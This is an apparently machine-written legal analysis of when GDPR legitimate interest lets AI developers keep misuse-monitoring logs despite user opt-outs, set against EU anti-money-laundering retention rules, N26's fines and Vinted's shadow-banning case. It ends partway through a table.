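# When safety monitoring may override a user's choice not to have data kept: the law and the limits for AI misuse logs

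## Misuse logs, opt-outs and the rules that govern them

Companies that run AI models keep records of what people ask and what the models answer, partly to catch the few people who use the models for fraud, hacking or worse. Some users, and many business customers, have told these companies not to keep their data. A conflict arises when a company says it must keep the data anyway because it would otherwise miss serious misuse.

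In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, mostly determines when safety monitoring may override a user's choice not to have data kept. A developer's logs must follow the GDPR's general rules on when an organisation may use personal data, for how long, and what happens when the person objects, because the law has no article on AI logs. The question became a commercial dispute in 2026 over Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for zero-retention customers, but banks and online marketplaces had already faced much the same rules.

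The provision that matters most here is Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, on legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators that enforce the GDPR, interprets it in *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026). The Board adopted this final text, Version 2.0, on 10 November 2026. It replaces the October 2024 consultation draft, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024). The final version keeps the draft's basic structure, with sections on fraud, network security, objections and reports to the police, but some of the reasoning has changed. Anyone who wants to rely on a paragraph of the draft should first check it against the tracked-changes copy on the EDPB's page for the guidelines.

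### What a log holds and what an opt-out turns off

A misuse-monitoring log is the record a developer keeps to detect or investigate harmful use of its system. It consists mainly of prompts, answers and any files the user uploaded. It also contains account data, such as an email address, payment details, an IP address and times of use. Automated systems add a classification score, which is a number or label for how likely a piece of content is to break a rule, and sometimes flag the chat or the whole account. If an employee reviews the case, the log will also include their notes. All of this, including the scores and notes, is personal data for as long as someone can link it to an identifiable person.

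These items differ a lot in how much they expose. If a user discussed their divorce, the transcript reveals everything they said about it, while a score attached to their account number reveals little. But nobody can check a score without the text behind it, and a user who disputes a ban will want the score checked.

People use "opt-out" for three quite different choices:

- a setting that stops the developer from training future models on the user's chats;
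- deletion of the chat history, which clears a conversation from the user's screen and should start its removal from the developer's systems;
- zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the developer does not store a business customer's prompts and answers after processing them, subject to stated exceptions.

Refusing one use of data does not by itself forbid another. The EDPB's draft guidelines start from the rule that each purpose needs its own legal basis, and that the organisation must decide the purpose and legal basis at the outset and tell the person about both. Training and misuse detection are separate purposes, so switching off training withdraws permission for training but does not change whether the developer may keep chats to detect misuse. If the developer never told users that it keeps chats for that purpose, offering a training switch does not correct the omission.

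The same separation binds the developer, which may not treat chats kept only for misuse detection as a reserve of training data. Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b), an organisation that collected data for one stated purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the old and new purposes, the nature of the data and the consequences for the person. A developer that moved chats from the safety log into a training set after the user had refused training would find it very hard to show compatibility under those factors.

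### Legal bases, time limits and who decides

Any use of personal data needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1). Performance of a contract, protection of someone's life and tasks of public authorities can matter in marginal cases, but arguments about misuse logs are nearly always about consent, legal obligation or legitimate interests. Which of these three the developer relies on determines how much effect a user's refusal has.

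| Legal basis | What the user can do | What happens to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, Article 6(1)(a) | Withdraw it at any time (Article 7(3)) | The developer must stop, and must erase on request unless another basis covers the use |
| Legal obligation, Article 6(1)(c) | No right to object | The developer keeps what the law requires, for as long as it requires |
| Legitimate interest, Article 6(1)(f) | Object (Article 21(1)) | The developer must stop unless it shows compelling grounds |

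Consent is a poor legal basis for detecting misuse, since a person planning a fraud can refuse it. Legal obligation is a solid basis but a narrow one, because the obligation must come from EU law or the law of a member state, and one imposed by a US statute does not count. That leaves legitimate interest, which does not require consent. Most of the law in this area concerns how far legitimate interest extends.

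Whatever the legal basis, the storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e) allows a developer to keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. If its reviewers look at flagged chats within two weeks and never go back more than three months, a two-year log is hard to defend, however serious the misuse it might contain.

The GDPR also distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how personal data are used, from the processor, which handles the data for the controller. A developer that runs a consumer chatbot is the controller. When a hospital or law firm sends prompts through the developer's business service, the customer is normally the controller and the developer is its processor. Article 28 then allows the developer to process the data only on the customer's documented instructions. When the service ends, the developer must delete or return the data, as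 the customer chooses, unless EU or national law requires it to keep them.

Misuse detection fits awkwardly into this arrangement because the developer wants to investigate the customer's staff for its own reasons, without the customer having asked. Under Article 28(10), a processor that starts deciding the purposes of processing itself counts as a controller for that processing. It then needs its own legal basis and must itself explain the processing to the people concerned. Developers can address this in the contract by naming themselves controllers for safety monitoring or by having the customer instruct them to do it. Neither option is available if the contract promises zero retention with no exception for misuse.

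### The legitimate-interest test

Article 6(1)(f) allows processing when three conditions, as set out by the EDPB, are all met: the controller or a third party has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the interests or fundamental rights of the person concerned do not override it. The controller must assess and document all three before processing starts. The EDPB also says that legitimate interest should not be treated as a last resort or chosen because it seems less strict than consent.

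An interest counts only if it is lawful, clearly articulated, and present and effective. In one of the draft's examples, a neighbourhood watch wanted to install cameras "for the greater good of society", which the EDPB found too vague even to begin the test. "AI safety" is a similarly vague reason for keeping every chat. In another example, a newspaper built a database of lapsed subscribers in case it launched a new magazine, but the interest was hypothetical because it had no plan for one. An AI developer's interest is similarly hypothetical if its reason for keeping chats is that "we may later discover kinds of misuse we cannot yet describe". A developer has a stronger case if it names a problem it already has, such as accounts that generate phishing emails.

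The Board distinguished the interests of a company or specific third parties from the general public interest, which is mainly for legislators to protect by imposing duties or tasks. But it accepted that a service provider may have a legitimate business interest in its customers not misusing the service, and that other customers and third parties may share that interest. This is probably the draft's most useful sentence for an AI developer, because it covers misuse that is neither fraud nor an attack on the developer's systems.

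Platforms' voluntary searches for illegal content also have some support. The EDPB (2026) consulted on separate guidelines about the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and reported that respondents welcomed its confirmation that legitimate interest may cover such searches. They fall under Article 7 of the act, which applies to intermediaries such as hosting services. A chatbot is not obviously an intermediary, but the analogy is still useful.

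Reports to the police need more care. Under Recital 50 of the GDPR, a company may have a legitimate interest in passing on evidence of a possible crime in individual cases. In the draft, the EDPB read this as covering evidence a company occasionally comes across, but not the systematic collection of data so that the police can have it later. A developer can therefore report a user it finds while enforcing its own rules, but it cannot use the possibility of such reports to justify keeping the log.

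A log's design matters for the necessity test, under which the EDPB asks whether the controller could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means. If it could, the processing cannot rest on legitimate interest. For a misuse log, the developer would have to consider whether it would be enough to keep only flagged chats, to keep classification scores without the text, or to keep the data for only a week. Because the alternative must be just as effective, the developer need not accept a less intrusive method that misses serious cases, but it does need evidence, from a trial or another source, that the method misses them.

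The balancing step covers the nature of the data, the effect on the person and what the person could reasonably expect. Several factors from the draft weigh against broad chat logs. The EDPB included the chilling effect of continuous monitoring on free expression and research. It also included exclusion from a service that has no real alternative, and a mistaken ban can amount to such exclusion.

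An opt-out matters most in judging what users expect. The Board wrote that neither a privacy notice nor common industry practice is enough in itself to make a use expected. Confidentiality rules and contract terms can also shape expectations. A customer who has paid for zero retention therefore seems to have about the strongest possible claim that they did not expect a log, unless the exception was visible when they signed. A user who has only switched off training has a much weaker claim, because that setting does not cover logging.

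People tell chatbots about their illnesses, sex lives and politics, and Article 9 requires such data to meet one of its listed conditions in addition to having a legal basis. Legitimate interest is not one of those conditions. In the draft, the Board followed the EU's Court of Justice and treated a whole dataset as sensitive if it contains one sensitive item and the controller collected everything together with no way of separating the items. Read literally, that would cover almost any large store of conversations, and passing the three-step test would then not be enough.

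The final guidelines are clearly more favourable to developers than the draft in how they treat safeguards that the GDPR already requires, such as data security and data minimisation. The draft counted only measures beyond the legal minimum in the balance. According to Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, Version 2.0 also counts the required safeguards, along with the benefits of the processing. A developer can now cite encryption, tight access rules and prompt deletion as part of its case. Wery also finds it still unclear how far a regulator may replace a controller's weighing with its own when the controller has acted reasonably.

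### Fraud, network security and the dispute over the recitals

The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, name two safety purposes as legitimate interests of the controller. Recital 47 covers processing "strictly necessary for the purposes of preventing fraud". Recital 49 covers processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate for network and information security, such as stopping malicious code and denial-of-service attacks.

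The GDPR recitals on fraud and network security cover only some AI misuse. The EDPB's draft described fraud as intentional deception to gain something the person is not entitled to. That includes using a chatbot to write fake bank emails, but not asking it for help with a pathogen, which deceives nobody. Recital 49 concerns the resilience of networks and systems, so it clearly covers an attack on the developer's servers, but much less clearly covers malware that a user writes with the model to attack a stranger's network. The recitals offer little support for retaining data about the worst kinds of misuse, which developers cite most readily when they defend retention, so the developer has to make its own case for a legitimate interest.

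The draft was strict even about fraud. The Board wanted controllers to specify the type of fraud and the data they needed, and it considered a bare reference to "combating fraud" in a privacy policy insufficient. The fraud had to be of substantial importance, and storage limitation applied to anti-fraud data like any other. The Board also warned that security cannot justify excessive processing, and recalled its predecessor's warning about firewalls, anti-virus and anti-spam tools that inspect the content of communications. A classifier that reads every prompt closely resembles those tools.

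The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth funded by the firm and more than 85 companies, sent the Board a long objection arguing that its position was too narrow. CIPL (2024) pointed out that under Recital 47 fraud prevention "constitutes" a legitimate interest, whereas the Board had written that it "may". It also opposed any distinction between preventing fraud and detecting it, arguing that without detection a company finds fraud only by accident or through complaints. Finally, it disputed the Board's view of users' expectations, arguing that privacy notices exist to shape them.

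Its most practical argument was that monitoring could not depend on consent, because offenders would refuse it, asking for it could tip them off, and the patterns that reveal fraud appear only in a sufficiently representative sample of users. The same reasoning applies to opt-outs. If choosing zero retention exempted a customer from all monitoring, careful offenders would choose it.

CIPL is right about the wording of Recital 47, but I doubt that the wording decides much.

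The recital covers only what is "strictly necessary", and the only way to know whether a log qualifies is to apply the necessity test. A recital also cannot override an article, and Article 6(1)(f) still requires the balancing test. The two sides disagreed less about detection than the objection suggests, because the draft accepted that detection can in principle count as prevention, given the risk of repetition. The Board discussed fraud checks under legitimate interest and did not ask for consent to them. The point about offenders opting out still supports monitoring customers who would rather not be monitored, but it does not show that the developer needs full transcripts, or needs them for any particular length of time.

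The Board's caution also has some support in practice. In March 2026, the Board published a digest of cross-border decisions in which regulators had applied the test (EDPB, 2026).

A trade outlet for the marketing industry reported that most of the controllers in McIntyre's (2026) digest failed at the balancing step. The digest covers cases that reached a regulator, so it overstates how often companies in general fail. McIntyre found decisions on fraud prevention and on the policing of user behaviour online, and was surprised at how far the outcome can depend on the member state's national law and social norms, so a log that passes in one country may not pass in another.

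### When the user objects

A developer that passes the three-step test may start a log, but under Article 21(1) a user may still object at any time, on grounds relating to their own situation, to processing that rests on legitimate interest. The developer must then stop processing the user's data unless it demonstrates "compelling legitimate grounds" that override the user's interests, or needs the data for legal claims.

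In the draft, the EDPB set this bar well above the original test. The grounds must be essential to the controller, or to the third party whose interest is at stake, and merely useful grounds would not normally qualify. The Board's example was protecting an organisation or its systems from serious immediate harm. Showing that the first assessment was correct is not enough. The controller carries the burden of proof and has to answer the specific objection, so sending everyone the same statement that safety comes first looks inadequate.

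While the developer checks the user's objection, the user can ask for restriction under Article 18(1)(d), which lets the developer keep storing the data but, with narrow exceptions, not otherwise use them. If the objection succeeds, the user can have the data erased under Article 17(1)(c). Article 17 also gives a right to erasure when the data are no longer necessary for their purpose, when the user withdraws consent and no other legal basis remains, and when the processing was unlawful from the start.

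The exceptions to the right to erasure in Article 17(3) cover freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. They do not include security or fraud prevention. A developer that wants to refuse erasure on safety grounds therefore has to show that the right does not apply in the first place, either because it still needs the data or because its grounds for keeping the data override the user's objection. It does not have to show this if a law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

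### One user, three requests

Suppose a subscriber in Ghent has talked to a chatbot about her divorce. The developer keeps a copy of every chat for 60 days to detect misuse, and its privacy notice explains this. She opts out of having her chats used for training, deletes the chat, and then writes to the company to say that her husband works there and she does not want it to keep the conversation at all.

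When a user turns off training, she withdraws consent under Article 7(3) if the developer relied on consent, or in substance objects under Article 21 if it relied on legitimate interest. Either way, the developer must keep her chats out of future training. The misuse log has a separate purpose and legal basis, so the opt-out does not affect it.

Deleting the chat triggers Article 17(1)(a). The developer no longer needs the conversation to show the user her history, so it must erase that copy. It can argue that it still needs the copy in the log until the 60 days are up, provided the 60 days were justified to begin with. It cannot ignore her request just because she pressed a button and cited no article. In the draft, the EDPB said that the GDPR sets no formal requirements for such requests, and that a controller must work out whether the person wants full deletion and ask if it is unsure.

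Her letter is the request with real force against the log, because it is an objection under Article 21(1), and her husband being on the staff is plainly a ground relating to her particular situation. The developer normally has one month to reply, and must freeze the copy in the meantime if she asks. If no system ever flagged the chat, the developer will struggle to show a compelling reason to keep it and should erase it. If the same account had also produced a series of fake bank emails, the developer would have a good case for keeping those chats, but not the one about the divorce, while it investigates and perhaps afterwards for legal claims.

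If she had used the model at work, under her employer's zero-retention contract, she would normally send requests about her data to her employer, which is the controller. The developer should have no copy of that data. If it kept one for its own safety purposes, it would have to show the employer the contract clause that allowed this and show her its own legal basis for keeping the copy.

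## Anti-money-laundering records and the N26 blacklist

If a customer closes her bank account and asks the bank to delete everything it holds about her, the bank will refuse to delete most of it. Unlike a chatbot developer, the bank does not have to weigh her reasons, because the law requires it to keep those records.

The law that overrides a customer's wishes also restricts what the bank may do with the records and sets a date for destroying them. N26, an online bank in Berlin, paid a small fine for keeping a list of former customers it had no reason to suspect, and much larger fines for reporting suspicions too late.

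### What a bank must keep, and for how long

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* sets out the European Union's new rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. They cover banks and other financial firms, crypto-asset providers, crowdfunding platforms, notaries and, for some of their work, lawyers. A covered firm must establish who its customer is and what the account is for, which is called customer due diligence. It must then assess the customer's transactions. If it knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect a link to crime, it must report this, whatever the amount, to the national financial intelligence unit (FIU), the public office that analyses such reports.

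Article 77 lists what the firm must keep:

- copies of the documents and information from customer due diligence, such as an identity card;
- the records needed to identify transactions;
- a record of each assessment of possible suspicion, with the circumstances the firm considered and the result, and a copy of any report;
- information that the firm exchanged with other firms in a formal partnership for sharing it.

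The duty to record assessments applies even when the firm decides that nothing was wrong. If a transfer sets off an alert and a compliance officer clears it in ten minutes, the customer stays on file as someone the bank once examined. This is hard on the customer, but a supervisor cannot tell whether a bank dismisses alerts too readily if the bank destroys the dismissed ones, and a second odd transfer may change how the bank interprets the first. Article 77 also forbids the firm from redacting any of these records.

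The firm must keep these records for five years after the business relationship ends. For a one-off transaction, the five years start on the day of the transaction, and for a rejected applicant, on the day of the refusal. A firm may therefore hold records that are almost twenty-five years old from an account that was open for twenty years. If AI logs followed the same rule, a chatbot provider would have to keep a user's first conversation for as long as the account stayed open, and then for five more years.

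When the five years are over, the firm must delete the personal data, unless another EU or national law, such as a tax law, sets a longer period for data collected for that law's purposes. Public authorities can require the firm to keep particular records for up to five more years, but they must decide case by case, and the extension must be necessary to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute money laundering or terrorist financing. The firm cannot extend the period itself just because the data might turn out to be useful.

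The Regulation does not apply until 10 July 2027, or two years later for football clubs and agents. Until then, Directive (EU) 2015/849 governs. Directives work through national statutes, so a German bank follows the German Money Laundering Act. The Directive also sets a retention period of five years after the relationship ends, but it lets each member state extend this by up to five more years. European Union legislators said they moved to a regulation, which binds firms directly, because member states had applied the rules unevenly.

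In the United States, Bank Secrecy Act regulations also require banks to keep records for five years. A bank must keep each suspicious activity report and its supporting documents for five years after filing, and a customer's identifying information for five years after the account closes. These are minimum periods, and the regulations do not require the bank to delete anything afterwards. In the EU, five years is ordinarily also the maximum.

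A customer cannot contract out of the European rules either. Under Article 72, a firm that reports to the FIU in good faith does not breach any contractual or legal restriction on disclosure. Article 79 prohibits anonymous accounts. A bank could not legally offer its business customers something like zero data retention.

### Limits on using the records

Article 76 covers what a firm may do with the data it has to keep. Bank records contain sensitive information, since a payment can show that someone visits a fertility clinic or belongs to a trade union. EU legislators allowed firms to use such data only as far as "strictly necessary" for preventing money laundering and terrorist financing. The firm must tell customers that it may use sensitive data, rely on accurate and current data from reliable sources, avoid biased or discriminatory decisions and apply a high level of security. These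 conditions are strict, but they come with an express legal permission to use sensitive data for a safety purpose, which AI developers lack.

For data on crimes, the firm needs procedures that keep allegations, investigations, court proceedings and convictions apart. A single field marked "money laundering" would not meet this requirement, because it would put a customer whose neighbour once accused him in the same class as a convicted launderer. A misuse-monitoring log can easily create the same problem by storing automated flags, reviewers' confirmations and court judgments all as "violation".

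Article 76(4) bars firms from using anti-money-laundering data for any commercial purpose. If a bank learns during an anti-money-laundering check where a customer's savings came from, it may not pass this information to its mortgage sales team. Under the GDPR's compatibility test alone, a company would have some room to argue for such a use.

The Regulation permits automated decisions, including those made with AI, under three conditions. The system may use only data from customer due diligence. A person must play a meaningful part in any decision to accept, refuse or drop a customer, or to change how closely the bank checks them. The customer must be able to obtain an explanation and challenge the decision. Privacy regulators already enforce a similar duty to explain automated decisions under the GDPR. In 2023, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information fined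 a bank €300,000 for refusing to give a customer understandable reasons for an automated decision (BlnBDI, 2024).

The right to an explanation and a challenge has one exception, for reports of suspicion to the FIU. Article 73 also forbids the firm and its staff to tell the customer that they have assessed a transaction, have reported it or may report it. This ban is meant to keep a launderer from moving the money before anyone can freeze it. The firm may share the information with the authorities, within its corporate group and, under conditions, with another firm involved in the same transaction.

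The ban can harm innocent customers. If the bank closed an account because of the same suspicion it reported, it probably can't give the customer a useful explanation, and she can't correct a mistake she doesn't know about. Her main remaining protection is that the report goes to a public office, where someone with no stake in the bank's decision may review it and drop the matter.

### Many reports and few prosecutions

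Germany publishes fairly detailed figures on what happens to suspicion reports. The 2024 figures come from the Financial Intelligence Unit's *Jahresbericht 2024*. The unit published its next annual report on 21 July 2026, and *FIU Annual Report 2025*, an analysis on the payments-law blog PayTechLaw, sets out the new figures.

| German FIU | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion reports received | 265,708 | 374,693 |
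| Transactions in those reports | about 1.7 million | about 3.2 million |
| Analyses sent on to other authorities | 87,731 | 67,024 |
| Replies from prosecutors | 41,821 | 41,743 |
| Urgent orders to halt transactions | 50 | 106 |

Reports rose by 41% in a year, while the number of analyses sent to law enforcement fell. *Reports of suspicion surge by 40% in Germany* (Boffa, 2026) also notes this contrast. The FIU sent on about 18 analyses for every 100 reports it received in 2025, compared with 33 the year before. Of the available figures, this ratio is the closest to the share of reports that lead to an investigation, but it is only a rough guide because one analysis can combine several reports. The FIU attributed the drop to a sharper focus on high-risk cases.

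The drop-off is larger at the prosecution stage. Of the 41,743 replies that prosecutors sent in 2025, PayTechLaw counted 1,669 that concerned a judgment, a penalty order, another court decision or an indictment. About 96% concerned proceedings that the prosecutor had discontinued. Many of these cases began in earlier years, so dividing 1,669 by the number of reports in 2025 would not give a success rate, but the proportion of reports that lead to one of these outcomes is clearly small.

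Critics can make a strong case that this record-keeping is disproportionate. Banks keep every customer's identity papers and payment records for years after the customer leaves, although almost no customers launder money and even the few whom a bank reports seldom end up in court. The low threshold for reporting may be part of the problem. The Compliance Finance Newsletter (February 2019), a German trade publication, quoted a speaker named Göres, who said that German banks used to check a suspicion themselves before reporting it. The Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, did not want them to, and a Frankfurt court had recently taken the same view. As a result, Göres said, banks now reported everything, and the reports were often unusable.

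The FIU replies that discontinued cases are still useful, because investigators often use the information in them to pursue the crime that produced the money. A prosecutor may drop the laundering charge against an account holder and still convict the fraudster who used the account. In one case from the 2025 report, an investigation of call-centre fraud with losses of €8 million, the FIU used 110 suspicion reports to identify 35 more people and ten shell companies. In another, a credit card fraud that affected more than 4.3 million cardholders and cost over €300 million, it found the pattern by analysing some 14 million transactions, but the scheme had already run for years despite several hundred suspicion reports. PayTechLaw objects that the FIU gives no solid data on how often its analyses contribute to a successful prosecution, so the FIU's reply rests on examples.

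A second answer to the objection is that keeping records and filing reports are separate duties. An investigator already looking into a suspect can ask the bank for that person's transactions whether or not the bank ever reported them, and Article 69 requires the bank to answer the FIU within five working days. The poor yield of the reports therefore does not prove that the stored records are useless, but it does not help to justify keeping them for five years either. That would require knowing how often investigators use records of customers who left four or five years earlier, which the German figures do not cover. The figures provide a reasonable case for keeping some records for some time, but the length of the period remains a matter for the legislators' judgment.

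Legislators set the five-year retention period for these records, so a bank does not have to justify its length to each customer. An AI developer that sets its own period can be required to justify it.

### A warning list of every former customer

A former N26 customer who was refused a new account complained to the Berlin privacy regulator, suspecting that the bank turned away all its former customers. The Senat von Berlin's *Stellungnahme des Senats zum Bericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit* (2019), the state government's response to the regulator's annual report for 2018, reproduces the regulator's account of the case without naming the bank.

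N26 admitted that it kept former customers' data to run a blacklist, "a kind of warning file", so that none of them could open another account. It argued that section 25h of the German Banking Act required it to take security measures against customers suspected of money laundering. But it weakened this defence by admitting that it blocked all former customers because it could not at the time tell those it suspected from those it did not.

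The regulator found this unlawful. A bank has to delete former customers' data or, where a law requires it to keep the data, block other uses. A file for screening new applications may list only people who are actually suspected of money laundering or whom the bank has another valid reason to refuse an account. The regulator cited legitimate interest under the GDPR, not the Banking Act, as the legal basis for that narrower file.

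The first problem with the bank's argument was purpose, because a duty to keep records so that the authorities can request them later does not permit the bank to check every new application against them. The second was necessity, because a list of suspected launderers would have been enough to keep them out. The longer list only spared the bank the work of separating suspects from everyone else on it, and a company's failure to build a system to separate them does not make the longer list necessary.

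BlnBDI's *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2019* names N26 and gives the fine as €50,000. The list held the first and last names of former customers, whether or not the bank suspected them. Enforcement Tracker's *N26*, an entry in its GDPR penalty database, dates the fine to March 2019. N26 had already admitted the mistake and promised to change its procedure. It accepted the fine and told the regulator that it would hire and train more data protection staff.

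The regulator did not object to warning lists as such. The same annual report for 2018 covers an insurer that had entered a policyholder in a shared database that warns German insurers of high-risk customers. A fixed rule triggered the entry after three reported claims within 24 months, but two of her claims were for losses that her policy did not cover. According to the Senat von Berlin document, the regulator accepted that companies that handle very large numbers of cases may use fixed criteria for such entries. But when someone complains, the company has to examine that person's case individually, even if it applied the criteria correctly. The insurer had the entry deleted after the regulator intervened.

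Together, the two decisions give a workable rule for a list of banned accounts. A developer may list a user after, for example, three confirmed violations, provided that its criteria cover only people it has grounds to suspect and that someone reads the chats if the user disputes the entry. It may not list everyone who ever deleted an account just because some of them were probably evading a ban.

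The new Regulation would further weaken the N26 defence. Article 77 requires a bank to record each assessment of suspicion and its result, so a bank that complies will have the information it needs to separate suspects from everyone else. If the bank's system automatically refused applicants whose names matched a list, Article 76(5) would also require a person to be meaningfully involved in each refusal, which would help applicants who merely share a name with someone on the list.

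### Larger fines for late reports

In May 2019, two months after the privacy fine, the German financial supervisor BaFin ordered N26 to clear backlogs in its computer monitoring of transactions, put its procedures in writing and identify a number of existing customers again (BaFin, *N26 GmbH*, 2019). The backlog fits the bank's own admission to the privacy regulator, because a bank that is behind in examining its alerts will struggle to say which of its former customers are suspects.

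BaFin's *N26 Bank GmbH* (2021) records that the bank was fined €4.25 million in June 2021 for submitting "a high number" of suspicion reports late. According to Startbase (2021), a news site for start-ups, N26 said that fewer than 50 reports from 2019 and 2020 were late. If that is right, the fine came to more than €85,000 per late report, which is more than N26 had paid for blacklisting all its former customers.

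In October 2021 BaFin also limited N26 to 50,000 new customers a month and appointed a special commissioner to monitor its progress. The immediate reason was poor risk management in IT and outsourcing, but BaFin added that slower growth would free resources for identifying customers, monitoring transactions and reporting suspicions. Because N26 was a young bank that depended on growth, the cap may well have hurt it more than the fine. Compliance Week reported in May 2024 that BaFin had lifted the cap after the bank improved its anti-money-laundering work.

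That same month BaFin imposed a second fine, of €9.2 million. As heise online's *Violation of money laundering regulations* explains, in 2022 N26 had "systematically" filed suspicion reports too late. N26 (2024) responded that it had spent over €80 million on staff and technology since 2022 and had already set aside more than the amount of the fine.

The two fines for late reporting total €13.45 million, 269 times the privacy fine. A compliance manager who looked only at these numbers would conclude that the bank should keep the data and file the report when in doubt, because missing or delaying a report costs far more than keeping too much data about too many people.

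The comparison is not quite fair, because the breaches differ. The privacy fine came less than a year after the GDPR took effect, for a practice that the bank admitted and agreed to stop. The reporting fines concerned a central duty of any bank, and the second was for a failure that N26 had promised to fix after the first. N26 was also a bigger company by then. The GDPR itself allows much larger privacy fines, up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for processing without a legal basis. In 2019 the Berlin regulator fined the landlord Deutsche Wohnen about €14.5 million, mainly over an archive of tenants' data that the company had no right to keep. The regulator noted that the company had built the archive deliberately and had contested the fine.

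Even with these allowances, the incentive probably exists, because the two kinds of breach are also discovered differently. A financial supervisor inspects a bank's reporting and can compare the date of each alert with the date of each report. An overlong list of former customers stays hidden until one of them tries to come back, is refused and complains. A bank is therefore more likely to get caught for reporting late than for keeping too much, whatever the size of the fines.

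The large number of recent reports is consistent with such an incentive but does not prove it. App-based banks like N26 filed 29% of all German suspicion reports in 2025, up from 13% the year before. According to PayTechLaw, the FIU attributed their large share to online account opening, heavy payment traffic, customers who trade in crypto-assets and greater exposure to fraud. These explanations are all plausible, but the figures do not distinguish their effects from those of defensive reporting by banks that had seen N26 pay.

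### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

The basic reason for overriding the customer's choice is the same for money laundering and AI misuse. CIPL points out that offenders would refuse consent to fraud monitoring, and this also applies to launderers and people who misuse a chatbot. Both may also close an account when they sense trouble, so a rule that erased everything on closure would help them. If a legislature accepts this reasoning for payments, it is hard to argue that applying it to prompts and answers is unreasonable in principle.

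The N26 decision also carries over to AI developers, with the qualification that it concerns what is kept after screening. A bank may lawfully monitor all its customers' transactions, since it cannot find the suspicious ones otherwise. N26 broke the law later, by keeping everyone's name on a blacklist after it had failed to sort the suspects from the rest. The equivalent for an AI developer is to have automated systems check all chats during a short period, and then to keep only those that gave it grounds for suspicion for longer. A developer that keeps every chat for two years because its classifiers cannot identify the dangerous ones is making the same argument the regulator rejected from N26.

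The comparison with banks fails first because no general statute requires AI developers to keep records of their users or report suspicious ones, although a US duty to report child-abuse material does apply to them. A developer therefore cannot normally rely on legal obligation to justify keeping records, or treat banks' five-year retention period as a general standard for safety records. Legislators paired that period with a duty to delete the records, a ban on commercial use, human involvement in decisions about customers, and a public office to receive the reports. A developer can adopt similar limits voluntarily, which would help it in the balancing test, but it can also drop them by changing its terms of service.

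AI developers have no equivalent of Article 72 to release them from a promise not to keep data. This matters most where a customer has paid for zero data retention, because that service is lawful and the customer can expect to receive it. A business that opens a bank account, by contrast, knows or could easily find out that the bank must keep records whatever the contract says.

Chat logs can also reveal more than payment records. A bank sees a transfer of €180 to a clinic, while a chatbot's logs may show why the customer went there, what she fears and what she has not told her husband. The Regulation gives some conversations more protection than payments. Under Article 70, a lawyer does not have to report what a client says while the lawyer is assessing the client's legal position or defending the client in court, unless the lawyer is taking part in the crime, gives the advice for the purposes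 of money laundering or knows that the client wants it for that. The lawyer must still keep records. People ask chatbots many of the questions they would put to a lawyer, so even the strictest European model for safety records offers little support for treating such conversations like bank transfers.

Suspicious activity is also harder to recognise in a conversation than in a bank transaction. Transactions have amounts, dates and counterparties, and banks have decades of experience with patterns such as a large sum split into many small deposits. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority must publish guidelines on signs of suspicious activity by July 2027, whereas AI developers write their own lists. A question about how a poison works may come from a murderer, a nurse or a crime novelist, often in the same words. More false alarms put more innocent people in whatever records the developer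 keeps long term.

Article 73 requires a bank to conceal a suspicion report from its customer, but normally no such provision requires an AI developer or online marketplace to conceal its suspicion of a user. A developer or marketplace that does so has chosen secrecy and must defend that choice under the GDPR's ordinary transparency rules.

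## Vinted's hidden bans and refused deletion requests

Vinted, a large Lithuanian online marketplace for second-hand clothes, restricted some users it suspected of breaking its rules without telling them. Unlike a bank that has reported a customer, Vinted had no legal duty to keep this secret, and it relied on its legitimate interest in keeping the platform safe. The Lithuanian privacy regulator rejected that defence, and a court agreed with the regulator. The EU's Court of Justice must now decide whether a hidden ban can be lawful.

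The regulator also objected to the way Vinted answered blocked users who asked it to delete their data.

### Three blocked users

The Supreme Administrative Court of Lithuania's *Administracinė byla Nr. eA-2296-822/2025* (2025), an order in the later appeal, describes three users who complained to the French privacy regulator. One had made three sales before Vinted blocked her account. In January 2021 she asked the company to delete the account because she saw no point in leaving her bank details on a site she could not use.

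Vinted replied the next day that her request named none of the grounds for erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR. It said that it had blocked her for breaking the rules and that it kept blocked users' data to protect the platform from rule-breakers. It added that she could complain to a regulator or a court. The two other users got nearly identical replies. One of them had also asked for a copy of his data and said he had received no answer.

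The French regulator passed the complaints to its Lithuanian counterpart, the State Data Protection Inspectorate, because Vinted has its headquarters in Lithuania. When the Inspectorate asked why Vinted had kept the data, the company gave much better reasons than it had given the users. It said people might delete an account to escape their obligations or bad reviews, and that it kept payment data because users had 13 months to dispute a transaction. It also had a planned deletion date, 22 January 2022, for the data of the man who wanted a copy. Vinted could have included all of this in its original replies without helping anyone to cheat.

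In July 2022 Vinted also told the Inspectorate that it had "shadow blocked" the first woman's account. The account still worked, but other users could not see what she did on the platform. Vinted did not tell users about these restrictions. After 30 days it blocked them completely, and only then informed them.

### The fine and the appeals

The Inspectorate decided the three complaints in February 2024. On 2 July 2024, it fined Vinted €2,385,276, nearly 48 times the fine N26 had paid over its blacklist (State Data Protection Inspectorate, 2024, *A company operating an online second-hand clothing trading and exchange platform*). It took into account that the infringements crossed borders, affected many people and lasted a long time. It described the aim of shadow blocking as getting a suspected rule-breaker to leave without knowing how Vinted was using their data.

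The EDPB's *Lithuanian SA*, the Board's summary of the decision, matches the infringements to these articles:

| What Vinted did | Principle or duty it breached | GDPR article |
|---|---|---|
| Refused deletion because the user had named no ground, and did not state every purpose for keeping the data | Fairness, transparency and clear reasons for a refusal | 5(1)(a), 12(1) and 12(4) |
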